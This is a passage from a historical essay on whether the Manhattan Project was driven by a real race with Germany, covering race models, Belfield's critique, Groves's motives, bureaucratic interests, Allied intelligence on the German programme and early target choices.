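| Both know the lead, averaged over all possible leads | 67% | 42% |
| Neither knows any capability | 50% | 0% |

Knowledge does harm here because most races are fairly close, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind cuts corners. When the lead is wide, knowledge makes the leader more careful. At full enmity, this happens whenever the lead exceeds 0.5, which is a quarter of the time. According to the abstract of *Racing to the precipice*, extra teams can also increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

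In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager modelled states that trade safety for performance while developing a dangerous military technology, where a disaster would affect all of them. They found that when capabilities are revealed, states that are far apart compete less, while closely matched states have reason to compete harder. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues had assumed the extreme case, in which even the smallest lead wins outright.

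Trailing states do not always take risks, either. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a trailing state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

These results apply only loosely to the Manhattan Project. The disaster in the models is an accident that happens when somebody deploys the technology, whereas the main danger from nuclear weapons came from weapons that worked. The models also assume that the rival is really competing. But they help answer whether the Americans would have been better off knowing more about Germany. By 1944 the Americans were about as far ahead of Germany as a competitor can be, and in that position better information should have made them more willing to slow down.

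### Did fear bring the bomb a decade early?

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks at Cambridge, gives the modern statement of this view in *Are you really in a race?* (2022). He argues that the scientists of the Manhattan Project were good people who mistakenly believed they were in a desperate race with Hitler. None of Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had a serious nuclear programme during the war. The project never had to deter a German bomb, so its main effect was to bring nuclear weapons into the world sooner. Belfield thinks it plausible that they came "perhaps a decade" early, and sees the same mistake in the missile gap. He and Christian Ruhl, a researcher on global security, published a shorter version of the argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in July 2022.

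Belfield gives three reasons for the estimate. The United States would probably not have made such an effort without scientists who pressed for it and volunteered to do the work. In its peak year the project took 0.4 per cent of the country's economic output, which would have been harder to justify in peacetime. And the Soviet Union caught up in four years only because its spies had learned so much from the American project.

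These are good reasons to think that the bomb came early, but they do not show that it came ten years early. The Americans took about three years from the start of full production. For the first bomb to arrive in 1955, a government would have had to start in 1949 and take six years, for example, or start in 1947 and take eight. Either is possible, but Belfield does not argue for any particular start date or pace. The point about cost is also a better argument for a slower programme than for a much later one, since a government could have spread the same spending over more years.

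There is also evidence for a shorter delay. The MAUD Committee thought in 1941 that no nation would risk being without the bomb, even after the war. Oppenheimer recalled, in the lecture that Meade published, that the British had officially concluded they must explore it with all vigour "even if it had, were to have, no effect whatever" on the war's outcome. He added that they soon found they lacked the resources to do it alone, which would have delayed them but probably not ended their interest. Franck and colleagues thought that other countries could catch up within a few years. That estimate assumes those countries had seen a bomb work and were trying hard to match it, so it is closer to a minimum than to a forecast of how long a bomb would have taken without the Manhattan Project.

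A delay of several years is a fair guess, then, and a decade is near the top of the plausible range. The length matters because Belfield suggests that international control might have had better prospects if the first bomb had come after Stalin's death in March 1953, which would have required a delay of nearly eight years. A delay of five years would have put the first test in the summer of 1950, when Stalin was still in power and the Korean War was starting.

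Belfield's two main cases also cannot show that governments usually overestimate their rivals. A reader pointed out that both cases support the essay's conclusion, and that the essay only briefly mentions counterexamples, such as the American estimate that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build an atomic bomb. Belfield accepted the criticism and said the essay was a cautionary tale, intended to make people stop and check.

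### Einstein's regret and the problem of hindsight

Belfield and Ruhl write that Einstein and Szilard later called their involvement the greatest mistake of their lives. Einstein certainly regretted the 1939 letter. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Albert Einstein, Leó Szilárd and the letter that led to Manhattan Project*, he said "I would have never lifted a finger" had he known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. In 1954 he told the chemist Linus Pauling that signing the letter was the "one great mistake" of his life, though Pauling's diary also records his excuse that there had been a danger of the Germans making the bomb.

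Einstein (1952) was less apologetic in print. In *On My Participation In The Atom Bomb Project*, he told a Japanese magazine that he "did not see any other way out", because the Germans might have been working on the problem with a good chance of success. He then described something very close to the security dilemma. As long as nations prepare for war, he wrote, they feel compelled to prepare even the most abominable weapons so as not to be left behind, and this leads inevitably to war. He concluded that opposing particular weapons was hopeless and that only abolishing war would help.

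Einstein probably blamed himself for too much. His letter produced a grant of $6,000, but the MAUD report persuaded the Americans two years later. More importantly, his regret always depended on something he could not have known in 1939. Belfield's whole argument that the race was an illusion likewise depends on German records that the Americans did not have in 1942. Germany had excellent physicists, and if the Americans had wrongly dismissed the threat, the Nazis might have gained a monopoly on atomic bombs. Another reader of Belfield's essay made the same objection, arguing that when so much is uncertain, people should weigh the possible outcomes and not simply be sceptical.

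Belfield largely agrees. The essay calls the scientists "arguably right, ex ante", meaning given what they knew at the time, and the article with Ruhl says they were "surely right" to press for the project in 1942. Belfield defends the narrower claim that accurate information about Germany would have been very valuable in 1942 or 1943, and that it did not stop the work when it arrived in 1944. On this reading, the scientists' duty in 1942 was to keep checking whether the race was real and to be ready to act on the answer.

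The illustrative numbers used earlier for the insurance case also give a rough value for checking whether Germany would get the bomb. They put the chance of a German bomb in 1942 at one in five, the cost of building at 20 units and the expected benefit at 100. If spies could have found out for certain, four times in five they would have reported that Germany was not going to get the bomb, and the government would have saved the 20 units. So the information was worth up to 16 units, nearly as much as the project would cost. If building also makes a third country's bomb more likely, a harm put at 80 units, the total cost rises to 100 and the information is worth up to 80. Checking is therefore worth more when the danger of starting a new race is greater.

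No spy could have offered certainty, and a government at war could not have waited for it. But it could investigate while it built the bomb, and even a late answer would have been useful if it arrived before the bomb was finished and tested. The United States got the order wrong by approving full production at the end of 1942 and starting serious intelligence work the following summer.

Belfield grants that the project was justified in 1942, so the disagreement with the insurance case is mostly about what should have accompanied the project. Someone who thinks only of Germany can build in secret and leave planning for the peace until later, but anyone who expects the bomb to alarm the Soviet Union has reason to approach Moscow while the work is still going on, as Bohr suggested. Both should want to know when the German danger has passed, and treat that news as a reason to reconsider.

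## The case that the rival justified what was wanted for other reasons

News that a rival has fallen behind gives people a reason to reconsider a weapon only if they were building it because of the rival. Leaders and institutions often had other reasons, such as winning a different war, keeping a lead after it, learning what the weapon could do or showing results for the money spent. On this view, the rival mattered mainly because it made a programme easy to defend.

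People can use a rival to justify what they want for other reasons without lying. An officer can sincerely fear a German bomb and still want an American one after Germany has lost. If this view is right, such people will be slow to respond to good news about a rival and will soon name another. Officials did not have to use the German danger to persuade voters, because the Manhattan Project was secret. The danger mattered most to the scientists, many of whom, like Rotblat and Szilard, gave it as their reason for working on the bomb.

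### What General Groves wanted

The best evidence comes from General Groves, who took charge of the project in September 1942 and published a memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, twenty years later. Isegoria's blog post *American strategy was based upon the assumption that an invasion of the* (2025) quotes a passage in which Groves acknowledges that people often explained the bomb as a way to stop Hitler getting it first. He replied that the decision to make an all-out effort was "based upon using it to end the war".

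Groves's memoir is weak evidence of why the government started the work, because he was not there for all of that decision. By his own account, Roosevelt's advisers recommended a great expansion of the work in June 1942, three months before Groves was appointed. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog treats the approval of full-scale production in mid-1942 as the step that set the United States apart. Compton and Bush both cited Germany when they argued for the work that year.

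Groves was consistent about how he understood his orders. He told the 1954 Oppenheimer hearing that Stimson had instructed him to produce the bomb as early as possible to end the war, and to save every day he could. Those orders gave him no reason to stop when Germany surrendered, because the war with Japan was still going on.

Groves put the same purpose in writing before the bomb existed. In April 1945, when Roosevelt had just died and Truman needed a briefing, Groves (1945), in *Atomic Fission Bombs*, told Stimson that the weapon should help win the war more quickly and save American lives. He added that if the United States continued to lead in atomic weapons, "its future will be much safer". He did not list stopping Germany among the purposes. Much later in the document, he reported that a German bomb no longer appeared possible in this war, and he drew no conclusion from that about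 the pace of work.

The memo includes the sentence "The target is and was always expected to be Japan," which Arjun Makhijani, who has written about the choice of target, calls puzzling. It is also hard to reconcile with a story Groves told in retirement. According to Time, he recalled briefing Roosevelt on 30 December 1944, when a German counter-attack had stalled the Allied advance, and finding the president "perfectly prepared" to use the bomb on Germany. Both statements could be true if planners had assumed that Germany would fall before a bomb was ready, though "always" is a strong claim to make about a project that began out of fear of Germany.

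The memo's plans are stronger evidence of other aims. Groves thought it evident that the United States "must maintain the leadership in the field of atomics", and he proposed better bombs, atomic engines for ships and continued buying of uranium. In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had already set up a trust with $25 million to acquire ore outside their own territories. That September, the two governments made a deal with Belgium for a large quantity of Congolese uranium and some control over the deposits for another ten years. They were also seeking thorium, another possible nuclear fuel, in Brazil, the Dutch colonies and southern India.

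A ten-year contract could hardly have been aimed at a German government that was about to fall. Groves gave an ordinary commercial reason for it, to avoid using up North American ore, but he also described a policy of "gaining control of uranium ores throughout the world". Someone who thinks of the bomb as insurance can reasonably answer that controlling the ore was insurance too, against whichever country came next. But anyone who gives that answer accepts that by 1944 the policy no longer depended on Germany.

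Groves also wanted to learn what the bomb would do. He preferred Kyoto, Japan's former capital, as the target, partly because it had about a million people and was large enough "for us to gain complete knowledge of the effects of an atomic bomb". He also gave military reasons, including the city's war industry. Stimson refused because of Kyoto's history and the damage that destroying it would do to America's standing after the war. Groves asked again at least half a dozen times and was still asking by cable in July, when Stimson was at the Potsdam conference.

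### Groves and the Soviet Union

Groves made his best-known statement about the Soviet Union at the 1954 hearing. A review excerpted in Book Marks' *5 Reviews You Need to Read This Week* (2025) quotes him as saying that he had no illusions about Russia, which he called "our enemy", and that the project "was conducted on that basis". He said he had reached this view about two weeks after he took charge, which would be early October 1942, when the Soviet Union was an ally fighting at Stalingrad. The reviewer asks whether the bombing of Japan was also meant to impress Stalin.

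The testimony does not go that far. The hearing was about whether Oppenheimer, who had had Communist friends and relatives, could be trusted with secrets, and in 1954 Groves had good reason to present himself as someone who had distrusted Russia early. "Conducted on that basis" can also mean simply that he kept secrets from the Russians. In a filmed interview in 1963, Freed asked Groves to comment on the claim. Groves began by calling Russia an enemy "in the sense that it was a future enemy". Freed stopped him and asked him to start again so that the question could be left out of the film. The second time, Groves talked only about secrecy, which he said meant protecting the work from Germany, Japan, Russia and in general "every other nation".

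Rotblat gives more direct evidence in *Leaving the Bomb Project*, where he recalls Groves talking at dinner in March 1944 about subduing the Soviets. If Groves meant it, he had another reason for the project months before the Alsos mission reached Strasbourg.

This account rests on Rotblat's memory alone of a conversation at the table of the physicist James Chadwick. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, notes that Rotblat's story of leaving the project is more complicated than the usual version and apparently did not become public until his 1985 article. By then both Groves and Chadwick were dead. Rotblat repeated the account in an interview, *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994* (Spencer, 1994), with "true" purpose in place of "real" purpose. The two versions agree closely, but both come from Rotblat, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

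Together, the three statements make it very likely that Groves regarded the Soviet Union as a future enemy during the war, and plausible that he said something like what Rotblat remembered. They don't show that opposing the Soviet Union was the government's purpose, since Groves did not set that purpose and his written orders concerned the war in progress. But Groves had the most day-to-day power over the project, and he would have seen little reason to slow it down because of good news from Germany.

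### Two billion dollars in secret

The project eventually cost more than $2 billion, according to OSTI. Bush's report of December 1942 had itemised about half a billion of that. Almost nobody in Congress knew what the money was for. Groves's memo names seven members whom Roosevelt had allowed officials to tell about the project's general purpose. The War Department had drawn the money from general funds for army engineering and for speeding up production.

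By early 1945 this arrangement was under strain. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, dated 25 February, Under Secretary of War Patterson (1945) warned Stimson that Congress was growing restless. Constituents were telling members about a mysterious project with 120,000 workers, and there were rumours of great waste. A Senate committee led by Harry Truman had earlier decided to inspect the Hanford site, but the War Department had turned it away. Now Congressman Albert Engel was threatening to demand an investigation. Patterson and Groves had met Engel and two colleagues the day before. Patterson told them that he did not know the nature of the project himself but that Bush and other highly qualified people were behind it.

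Patterson's memo does not mention a German bomb. He had told a House subcommittee in closed session that the work was "most important to the winning of the war", and he relied on the standing of the scientists and companies involved. So in this case officials sought money from Congress by asking legislators to trust them rather than by citing the rival. This made the officials personally responsible for the result.

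James Byrnes ran the wartime agency that coordinated American production and had spent ten years in the Senate, according to the Nuclear Museum's profile of him. On 3 March 1945 he warned Roosevelt that spending on the bomb project was approaching $2 billion with no definite assurance of a weapon. He said Congress might keep cooperating while the war lasted, but the project would face relentless investigation and criticism if it failed.

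In this memo, Byrnes asked for a review by a few scientists with no connection to the project, because even eminent scientists might continue a project rather than admit it had failed. He also suggested that the work might continue on a smaller scale. Historians usually cite the memo as evidence of pressure to finish the bomb and use it, but Byrnes's own proposal was more cautious. Senior officials rarely proposed an outside check on the work, and Byrnes did so because of its cost, not because of anything he had learned about Germany.

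The sunk-cost fallacy and the fear of blame can both lead officials to continue a costly project. The sunk-cost fallacy is the mistake of treating money already spent as a reason to spend more. But officials who would be blamed for a failure can still avoid that blame if the project succeeds, so it can be rational for them to continue even when their country would do better to drop it.

In the illustrative figures for late 1944, with the Alsos evidence accepted, finishing the bomb was worth 0.5 units as insurance against Germany and cost 5, so the country would lose 4.5 by going on. Suppose an official cares about the country's losses but also expects blame worth 10 units if the project stops with nothing to show. That official loses 10 by stopping and 4.5 by continuing. Better news from Germany hardly changes the comparison, because the blame does not depend on Germany. Further spending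 makes stopping look even worse, since there is more to answer for and less left to spend on finishing.

Groves described something similar in his memoir. He wrote that the United States was at first in no way committed to using atomic weapons, but as it spent more money and effort on them, "the government became increasingly committed to the ultimate use of the bomb". Patterson's assistant Jack Madigan reportedly said that if the project succeeded nobody would investigate it, and if it failed nobody would investigate anything else. Anders (1988) wrote in *Who Approved the Trinity Test* that the successful test in New Mexico proved the effort was "not an expensive failure".

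It is harder to show that this pressure changed any decision. The House subcommittee had not objected to Patterson's latest request. Two of the three congressmen he met were friendly, and he thought a rough breakdown of costs would satisfy Engel for a while. Officials also had an obvious reason to finish a weapon that was nearly ready, because American soldiers were dying in the Pacific. Accountability probably mattered more as a reason not to ask whether the project should continue than as one anyone weighed openly.

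### The dispute over atomic diplomacy

Historians have argued since the 1960s about whether the United States also used the bomb to impress Moscow. Gar Alperovitz made the case in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) and again at greater length thirty years later. In his account, American leaders knew by the summer of 1945 that Japan was close to defeat, and they had two promising ways to end the war before the invasion planned for November. They could assure Japan that it could keep its emperor, or they could wait for the shock of a Soviet attack, which Stalin had agreed to launch. They bombed Hiroshima before trying either. Alperovitz argues that they hurried because they hoped the bomb would strengthen their negotiating position in Europe and end the war before the Soviet Union gained much in Asia.

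His evidence includes the timing of the Potsdam conference, where Truman met Stalin. Truman put it off until the bomb was ready to test, and the test took place the day before the conference opened. Szilard also described visiting Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State, in May 1945. According to Szilard, Byrnes was worried about Soviet troops in Hungary and Romania and thought that a show of American military power might make Moscow more manageable. He also asked how Congress could be expected to pay for atomic research if it saw no results for the money already spent.

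Martin Sherwin traced the diplomatic hopes for the bomb back to Roosevelt in *A World Destroyed* (1975). Since Roosevelt had already rejected Bohr's plan, Truman inherited both an expectation that the bomb would be used and a hope that it would help in dealing with Stalin. In Sherwin's account, the expected advantage made officials less interested in alternatives to bombing Japan, without anyone having to choose to bomb it to impress Moscow.

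Barton Bernstein, writing in the same period, argued that American leaders used the bomb mainly to end the war quickly, and that intimidating the Soviet Union was a bonus. He and Alperovitz disagree most clearly about whether Truman would still have bombed Japan if there had been no quarrel with Moscow in 1945. Bernstein thinks he would have, while Alperovitz thinks he probably would not have needed or wanted to.

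Other critics reject more of Alperovitz's case. Robert James Maddox accused him of taking quotations out of context. Richard Frank, in *Downfall* (1999), relied on Japanese messages that the Americans had intercepted and decoded. In July 1945 Japan's foreign minister was still refusing unconditional surrender, even when his ambassador in Moscow suggested accepting it if the imperial house was preserved. Military messages showed a large build-up of troops on Kyushu, where the invasion was to begin. If Frank is right, Truman had good reason to doubt that either alternative would end the war soon.

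Bernstein's position fits the evidence best. It is consistent with what Byrnes told Szilard, and it explains why Groves and Stimson were preparing to use the bomb on Japan well before relations with Moscow broke down. Groves described Truman's part as "a decision not to upset the existing plans", which matches the view, shared by Sherwin and Bernstein, that the new president mostly continued a policy he had inherited. These historians disagree about how the project ended, but none of them shows that anyone started it to coerce the Soviet Union.

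American leaders also knew that their advantage would not last. Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum discussed with the President*, told Truman on 25 April that no other nation could reach America's position for some years, but that the United States was practically certain to lose its monopoly eventually. A temporary monopoly gives a government reason to exploit its lead, but also to negotiate before the lead disappears. That September, Stimson proposed approaching the Soviet Union directly about controlling the bomb.

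### Services, laboratories and contractors

After Japan surrendered, the United States no longer needed the bomb to shorten the war, and no other country had one. According to Time's *The Atomic Age*, Groves told a committee that the United States should keep making bombs until a workable international policy existed, at a cost of about $500 million a year. The wartime project had left behind factories, a laboratory and officers with experience in atomic weapons, all of which needed a peacetime purpose.

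The bureaucratic account of arms races holds that a country's weapons come from bargaining among organisations that want money, missions and prestige, and only partly from a judgement about what the enemy can do. The physicist Herbert York was the first head of the Livermore laboratory, which opened in California in 1952 as a competitor to Los Alamos, and he later directed research at the Pentagon. In *Race to Oblivion* (1970), he argued that the United States had set the pace for most steps in the arms race by its own decisions, often well before it needed to.

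Many of the people who promoted new weapons earned their living from them, but York thought it mattered more that they believed they were serving a vital cause and drew much of their self-respect from it. Such people readily believed alarming reports about the Soviet Union. York also found that some important choices had little to do with the enemy. He traced the one-megaton warhead planned for the first American ICBM to the fact that people count in tens and like round numbers.

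Rivalry between the armed services explains some decisions that a Soviet threat cannot. In 1949 the Air Force was to carry out any atomic attack with its long-range bombers, and the government had just cancelled the Navy's new aircraft carrier. Admirals told Congress that bombing cities with atomic weapons was immoral and would not win a war. In 1960 the Navy sent its first Polaris submarine on patrol, with missiles too inaccurate to hit much except cities. The submarines were militarily useful because they were very hard to destroy in a surprise attack, but the Navy's moral objection had faded once it had a nuclear mission of its own. During the 1950s the Air Force and the Army also each developed a missile with a range of about 1,500 miles, though the country hardly needed both.

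Scientists had their own reasons to proceed. Oppenheimer had opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, when the available design looked doubtful. In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much better one. In the hearing that Polenberg reprints, Oppenheimer said that if his committee had known what physicists learned later, it should have recommended going ahead "full steam". He described the new design as technically sweet, and said that when you see something like that you go ahead and do it. His remarks are evidence that the science was tempting, but they also fit the rival argument, since a design that works for one country will probably work for another. Oppenheimer also mentioned a hope, unrelated to any particular enemy, that ever bigger weapons would "put an end to major total wars".

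Contractors needed a steady supply of work. The political scientist James Kurth noticed in the early 1970s that when a large aerospace company came to the end of one major contract, the government tended to give it another for a similar weapon. Each new contract had a military justification, but it also came when the company's production line needed work. Elections added to the pressure, because factories employed voters and a candidate could accuse an opponent of neglecting the country's defences, as John F. Kennedy did over the supposed missile gap in 1960.

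York's history of the nuclear-powered bomber shows how a supposed rival could help a weak project. A reactor could in theory keep an aircraft in the air for days, but the shielding was extremely heavy and a crash would scatter radioactive material. In December 1958, with the programme struggling, the magazine *Aviation Week* reported that the Soviet Union was already flying such a bomber. The report was false, but supporters in Congress and industry used it to demand faster work. York and others in the Eisenhower administration resisted. Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961, after fifteen years and about $1 billion.

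Eisenhower gave the best-known warning about these interests in his farewell address of 17 January 1961. He told Americans to guard against the "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought" of the military-industrial complex, his term for the combination of a huge permanent military and a large arms industry, which was new to the country in peacetime. He also warned that public policy could become captive to "a scientific-technological elite". He was a former general who had spent eight years resisting requests for more weapons, so he was hard to dismiss as naive about defence.

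### Mixed motives and real threats

In the same speech, Eisenhower said that the country had an imperative need for its arms industry and faced a hostile and ruthless ideology. He saw no contradiction between this and his warning about the industry's influence, and there isn't one. A person who sells fire insurance on commission gains from exaggerating the risk of fire, but houses do burn down. The commission is a reason for the customer to get a second opinion, but it isn't evidence of how likely the house is to burn. Groves had institutional reasons for treating the Soviet Union as an enemy, and he was also right that it was spying on the project.

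The word "pretext" also fits some cases badly. In 1945 everyone inside the project knew that the war with Japan was a stated aim, so officials did not need a German threat to conceal it. Scientists who felt deceived when the work continued had often not been told what the generals were planning. The charge of pretext is more convincing for the nuclear-powered bomber, whose supporters repeated an unchecked claim because it helped a project they already wanted.

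Interests also explain the timing poorly. The services, laboratories and contractors wanted more money throughout the late 1940s, but Truman held the defence budget down. In April 1950 officials led by Paul Nitze of the State Department gave him NSC 68, a plan for a large build-up, but he did not commit to paying for it. North Korea invaded South Korea in June, and American defence spending more than tripled within three years. The plan predated the invasion, which supports the view that officials were looking for an occasion to justify it. But Truman refused the money until the invasion made the danger look much more serious.

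The perceived threat probably did most to determine how much the country spent, while organisational interests did more to determine what it bought and how hard any one programme was to stop. The bureaucratic account therefore explains duplicate missiles and a nuclear-powered bomber better than it explains the decision to have a nuclear arsenal at all. Proof that a weapon's advocates were self-interested cannot settle whether the weapon was needed. That requires evidence of what the rival is doing, preferably gathered by someone with nothing to gain from the findings.

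## What was known about the German bomb, and why the work went on

The Manhattan Project received evidence about Germany's uranium research piece by piece between 1943 and the spring of 1945. Each piece made a German bomb look less likely, yet the project kept speeding up. Historians can now compare what the Allies believed at each stage with what Germany was doing.

### What Germany was doing

In December 1941, as its invasion of the Soviet Union ran into trouble, Germany ordered its researchers to stop any work that would not produce results in time for the war. The Army therefore handed its uranium project to the Reich Research Council, a government science agency. The following June, Albert Speer became convinced that trying to build a bomb was futile, and only then started the V-2 rocket programme. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026)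 puts the cost of the rockets at about 2 billion marks, roughly as heavy a burden for Germany as the Manhattan Project was for the United States, and the cost of the uranium research at about 10 million.

Popp and colleagues also used the Manhattan Project's costs, staff and timetable to estimate what Germany could have built. Germany could not have built a uranium bomb. The Oak Ridge plants cost about $1.2 billion and by the end of the war used almost 1 per cent of American electricity. Germany generated less than a third as much power as the United States, and Allied bombers could have hit any plant of that size. Germany might have had a few plutonium bombs by 1944, but only if it had begun a determined programme by about mid-1940.

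In June 1940 an American journal published a paper from which German scientists could infer that reactors would make a new element, later named plutonium, that was suitable for bombs. A German Army report of February 1942 praised this element in its introduction and conclusion, but its technical chapters contained no work on it. American chemists had needed a cyclotron to make their first traces of plutonium, and Germany had none of useful size until late in the war. German factories produced about 14 tonnes of uranium metal during the war, while a single trial reactor at Oak Ridge held 100 tonnes.

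According to Popp and colleagues, Germany lacked, above all, anything like the Frisch-Peierls memorandum. Nobody in Germany worked out how a bomb would function or how much material it would need, so officials never had a serious proposal to accept or reject. Popp and colleagues therefore argue that the German bomb programme never started, rather than that it failed.

Mark Walker disagrees in part. He thinks whether Germany tried to build a bomb depends on what "try" means, since the Nazi state never made the industrial effort but its scientists did what they could with the materials they had. Both sides accept that Germany had no industrial programme, so their disagreement matters more for judging Heisenberg than for judging the Americans. But Popp and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the idea of a Nazi bomb has "absolutely no credibility". By their own estimate, Germany might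 have built a few bombs if it had started in 1940, and in 1942 nobody in Washington knew that it had not done so.

The best-known evidence of German ignorance comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where the British held ten German nuclear scientists for six months after the war and secretly recorded them. When they heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg guessed that "some dilettante in America" was bluffing. Otto Hahn told the others they were "all second raters" if the Americans had a uranium bomb. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, finds that the scientists had believed their reactor research was well ahead of everyone else's and that the Allies would be desperate to buy it.

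The transcripts are imperfect evidence because only an English translation survives and the scientists may have suspected that someone was listening. Some of them barely spoke, including Kurt Diebner, who ran a separate research group. Still, Heisenberg's confusion about the physics is hard to explain as an act, and Popp and colleagues conclude that Heisenberg had never tried to calculate a critical mass.

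German spies did not find out how far the American work had advanced. In February 1945 the FBI reported that Germany had sent questions to one of its agents in the United States, who was actually under FBI control. The questions were about heavy water, accidents in uranium laboratories and protective coatings for uranium metal. Wellerstein thinks they came from someone who was trying to build a reactor and did not know that large ones were already running at Hanford.

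### From suspicion to certainty

The British doubted the German threat before the Americans did. They had better sources in Germany and the neutral countries, including Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian chemist who worked for the scientific publisher Springer and spied for Britain. Wellerstein describes how, by the end of 1943, they could follow Heisenberg's movements too easily for it to seem likely that he was running a secret weapons project. They also saw no sign of industrial work on the scale a bomb would need, and they passed these conclusions to the Manhattan Project.

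German scientific journals were another source of information. During the war they published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays, many by the people a bomb project would have needed. Rudolf Peierls read this literature for the first few years and concluded that Germany had "no crash program". In August 1942 he and the physicist Klaus Fuchs reported that the recent German papers mostly dealt with minor matters. That same summer, Compton expected German bombs the following year.

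The Americans probably never studied the German journals systematically, according to Popp and colleagues, but in March 1944 Oppenheimer wrote to Major Furman, a Manhattan Project security officer, about one German article on uranium. Taken at face value, the article suggested that the Germans were far behind, but Oppenheimer warned that the ignorance it showed might be deliberate or feigned. Fuchs had raised the same possibility about an earlier paper.

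American officials were still worried in the summer of 1943. That August the Military Policy Committee, the small group that supervised the project, reported that Germany might have a usable bomb first if the war dragged on. It warned that the United States might then have "to stand the first punishing blows" before it could destroy the enemy. The report was secret and meant for the few people who already knew about the bomb, so the committee did not write it to frighten the public.

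Groves answered the British on 17 January 1944 in a letter to Field Marshal Sir John Dill, their senior military representative in Washington. He agreed that Germany was unlikely to use an atomic weapon, but would not treat this as final while there were definite possibilities to the contrary. He mentioned repeated reports that Germany had enough raw material, and the early interest of its scientists. These facts, he wrote, "must be explained away before we can safely disregard" the danger.

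Groves saw that failing to find a factory did not prove there was none, but each failure should still have lowered the estimated chance of a German bomb project. Suppose an official thinks there is a one in five chance that Germany has a large project, and that British spies would notice such a project 70 per cent of the time. Out of 100 imaginary cases, 20 have a project, and the spies miss 6 of those. If the spies find nothing, only those 6 cases and the 80 without a project remain, so the chance falls to 7 per cent. If an equally reliable and independent search of the journals also found nothing, the chance would fall to about 2 per cent. If an inspection on the ground that would catch 95 per cent of projects then found nothing, it would fall to about 0.1 per cent.

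The figures are only illustrative, and the journals and the spies would not have been independent sources if Germany was running a deception. But the figures do show what is wrong with the standard in the letter to Dill. The chance never reaches zero, so someone who insists on removing every doubt can always carry on. Nobody could have explained away the two facts Groves mentioned, because both were broadly true. Germany had uranium, and its scientists had taken an early interest in fission. Both facts fit a small reactor programme as well as a bomb programme, so they were little help in telling which one Germany had.

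Stimson described the race with Germany differently within a few months. In February 1944 he told several congressmen that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". In June he told some of the same men that "we had been in a serious race with Germany" in the early part of the work. Wellerstein reads this as a shift from using the German bomb to justify current work to using it to justify past work. The change of tense is weak evidence by itself, particularly because both records come from Bush. But Bush added at the June meeting that since the heavy bombing of German industry, the Americans were "probably now well ahead".

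The Alsos mission then looked for evidence by seizing papers and equipment from laboratories, questioning scientists and testing river water for radioactivity. In late November 1944 its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was not likely to have one "in a reasonable time". He called the German effort "small-time stuff", though he too wanted further confirmation.

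Groves was still not entirely satisfied. Late in 1944 American intelligence sent Moe Berg, an armed agent, to hear Heisenberg lecture in Zurich and judge whether he was working on a bomb. Berg thought Heisenberg was not. Wellerstein thinks this odd mission reflected a fear that the Germans might have stumbled on an easier method. He also points out that by then, anyone who knew the size of the American plants would have had to believe the Germans capable of miracles to fear a German bomb.

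The Allies became certain about the German program in the spring of 1945, when Alsos captured the remaining scientists and materials. The roughly 400 secret German reports it collected contained no trace of even the first stages of making a bomb. According to Time, Goudsmit later told a Senate hearing that leading German physicists had thought such weapons were "a hundred years away" and that the Allies were even further from success. Wellerstein adds that documents found much later suggest Alsos may have missed some things.

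| Date | What officials believed about Germany | Reason for the American bomb |
|---|---|---|
| June 1942 | Compton fears German bombs in 1943 | To avoid being second |
| August 1943 | The Military Policy Committee thinks Germany could be first | To be able to strike back |
| End of 1943 | The British conclude that the German work is going nowhere | No change in Washington |
| January 1944 | Groves thinks German use unlikely | Remaining doubts about Germany |
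| February 1944 | Stimson thinks a race is probably under way | To win the race |
| June 1944 | Bush thinks the Americans are probably well ahead | The race explains the earlier effort |
| September 1944 | No new finding | Possible use against Japan |
| November 1944 | Goudsmit finds no German bomb | Groves still has some doubt |
| March 1945 | Germany is close to defeat | A "necessity" apart from the race |
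| April 1945 | Groves thinks a German bomb no longer possible in this war | To shorten the war and keep a lead |

### The change of target

The Military Policy Committee held the first recorded discussion of a target on 5 May 1943, eighteen months before Goudsmit's finding. The committee thought the best place for the first bomb would be a gathering of Japanese warships at Truk, a Pacific harbour north of New Guinea. General Styer suggested Tokyo. Someone answered that the bomb should land in water deep enough to make salvage difficult if it failed to go off. According to the minutes, the committee chose the Japanese because they would be less likely than the Germans to learn from the bomb.

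Makhijani (1995), in *"Always" the target?*, treats the minutes as fragmentary evidence that senior planners assumed early on that they would use the bomb on Japan. Wellerstein (2013), in *Would the atomic bomb have been used against Germany?*, is more cautious. The choice of target came up last at a long meeting that also covered practical matters such as an administrative assistant for Oppenheimer. The discussion also shows that the committee took Germany seriously, since it wanted to keep an unexploded bomb away from people who might copy it.

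The lack of planning for using the bomb on Germany is better evidence. In August 1943 the committee expected a bomb by the autumn of 1944 or the start of 1945, when Germany might well still be fighting, and it thought Germany might have one too. Yet Makhijani found no plans for using the bomb there, even to help Allied troops fight their way across Europe after landing in France. Byers reports that several historians who have studied the documents agree that nobody considered such use systematically.

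Some historians also treat the choice of aircraft as evidence of the intended target. In the second half of 1943 the project picked the B-29, an American bomber that the Air Force never meant to send to Europe. An official history of the Atomic Energy Commission concludes that Japan must already have been the target. But national pride also influenced the choice. Norman Ramsey, who worked on delivering the bomb, had preferred the British Lancaster, and Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, writes that Groves was speechless when he found out. The head of the Air Force insisted that an American plane drop the American bomb. The choice of the B-29 is therefore weaker evidence about the target than it first seems.

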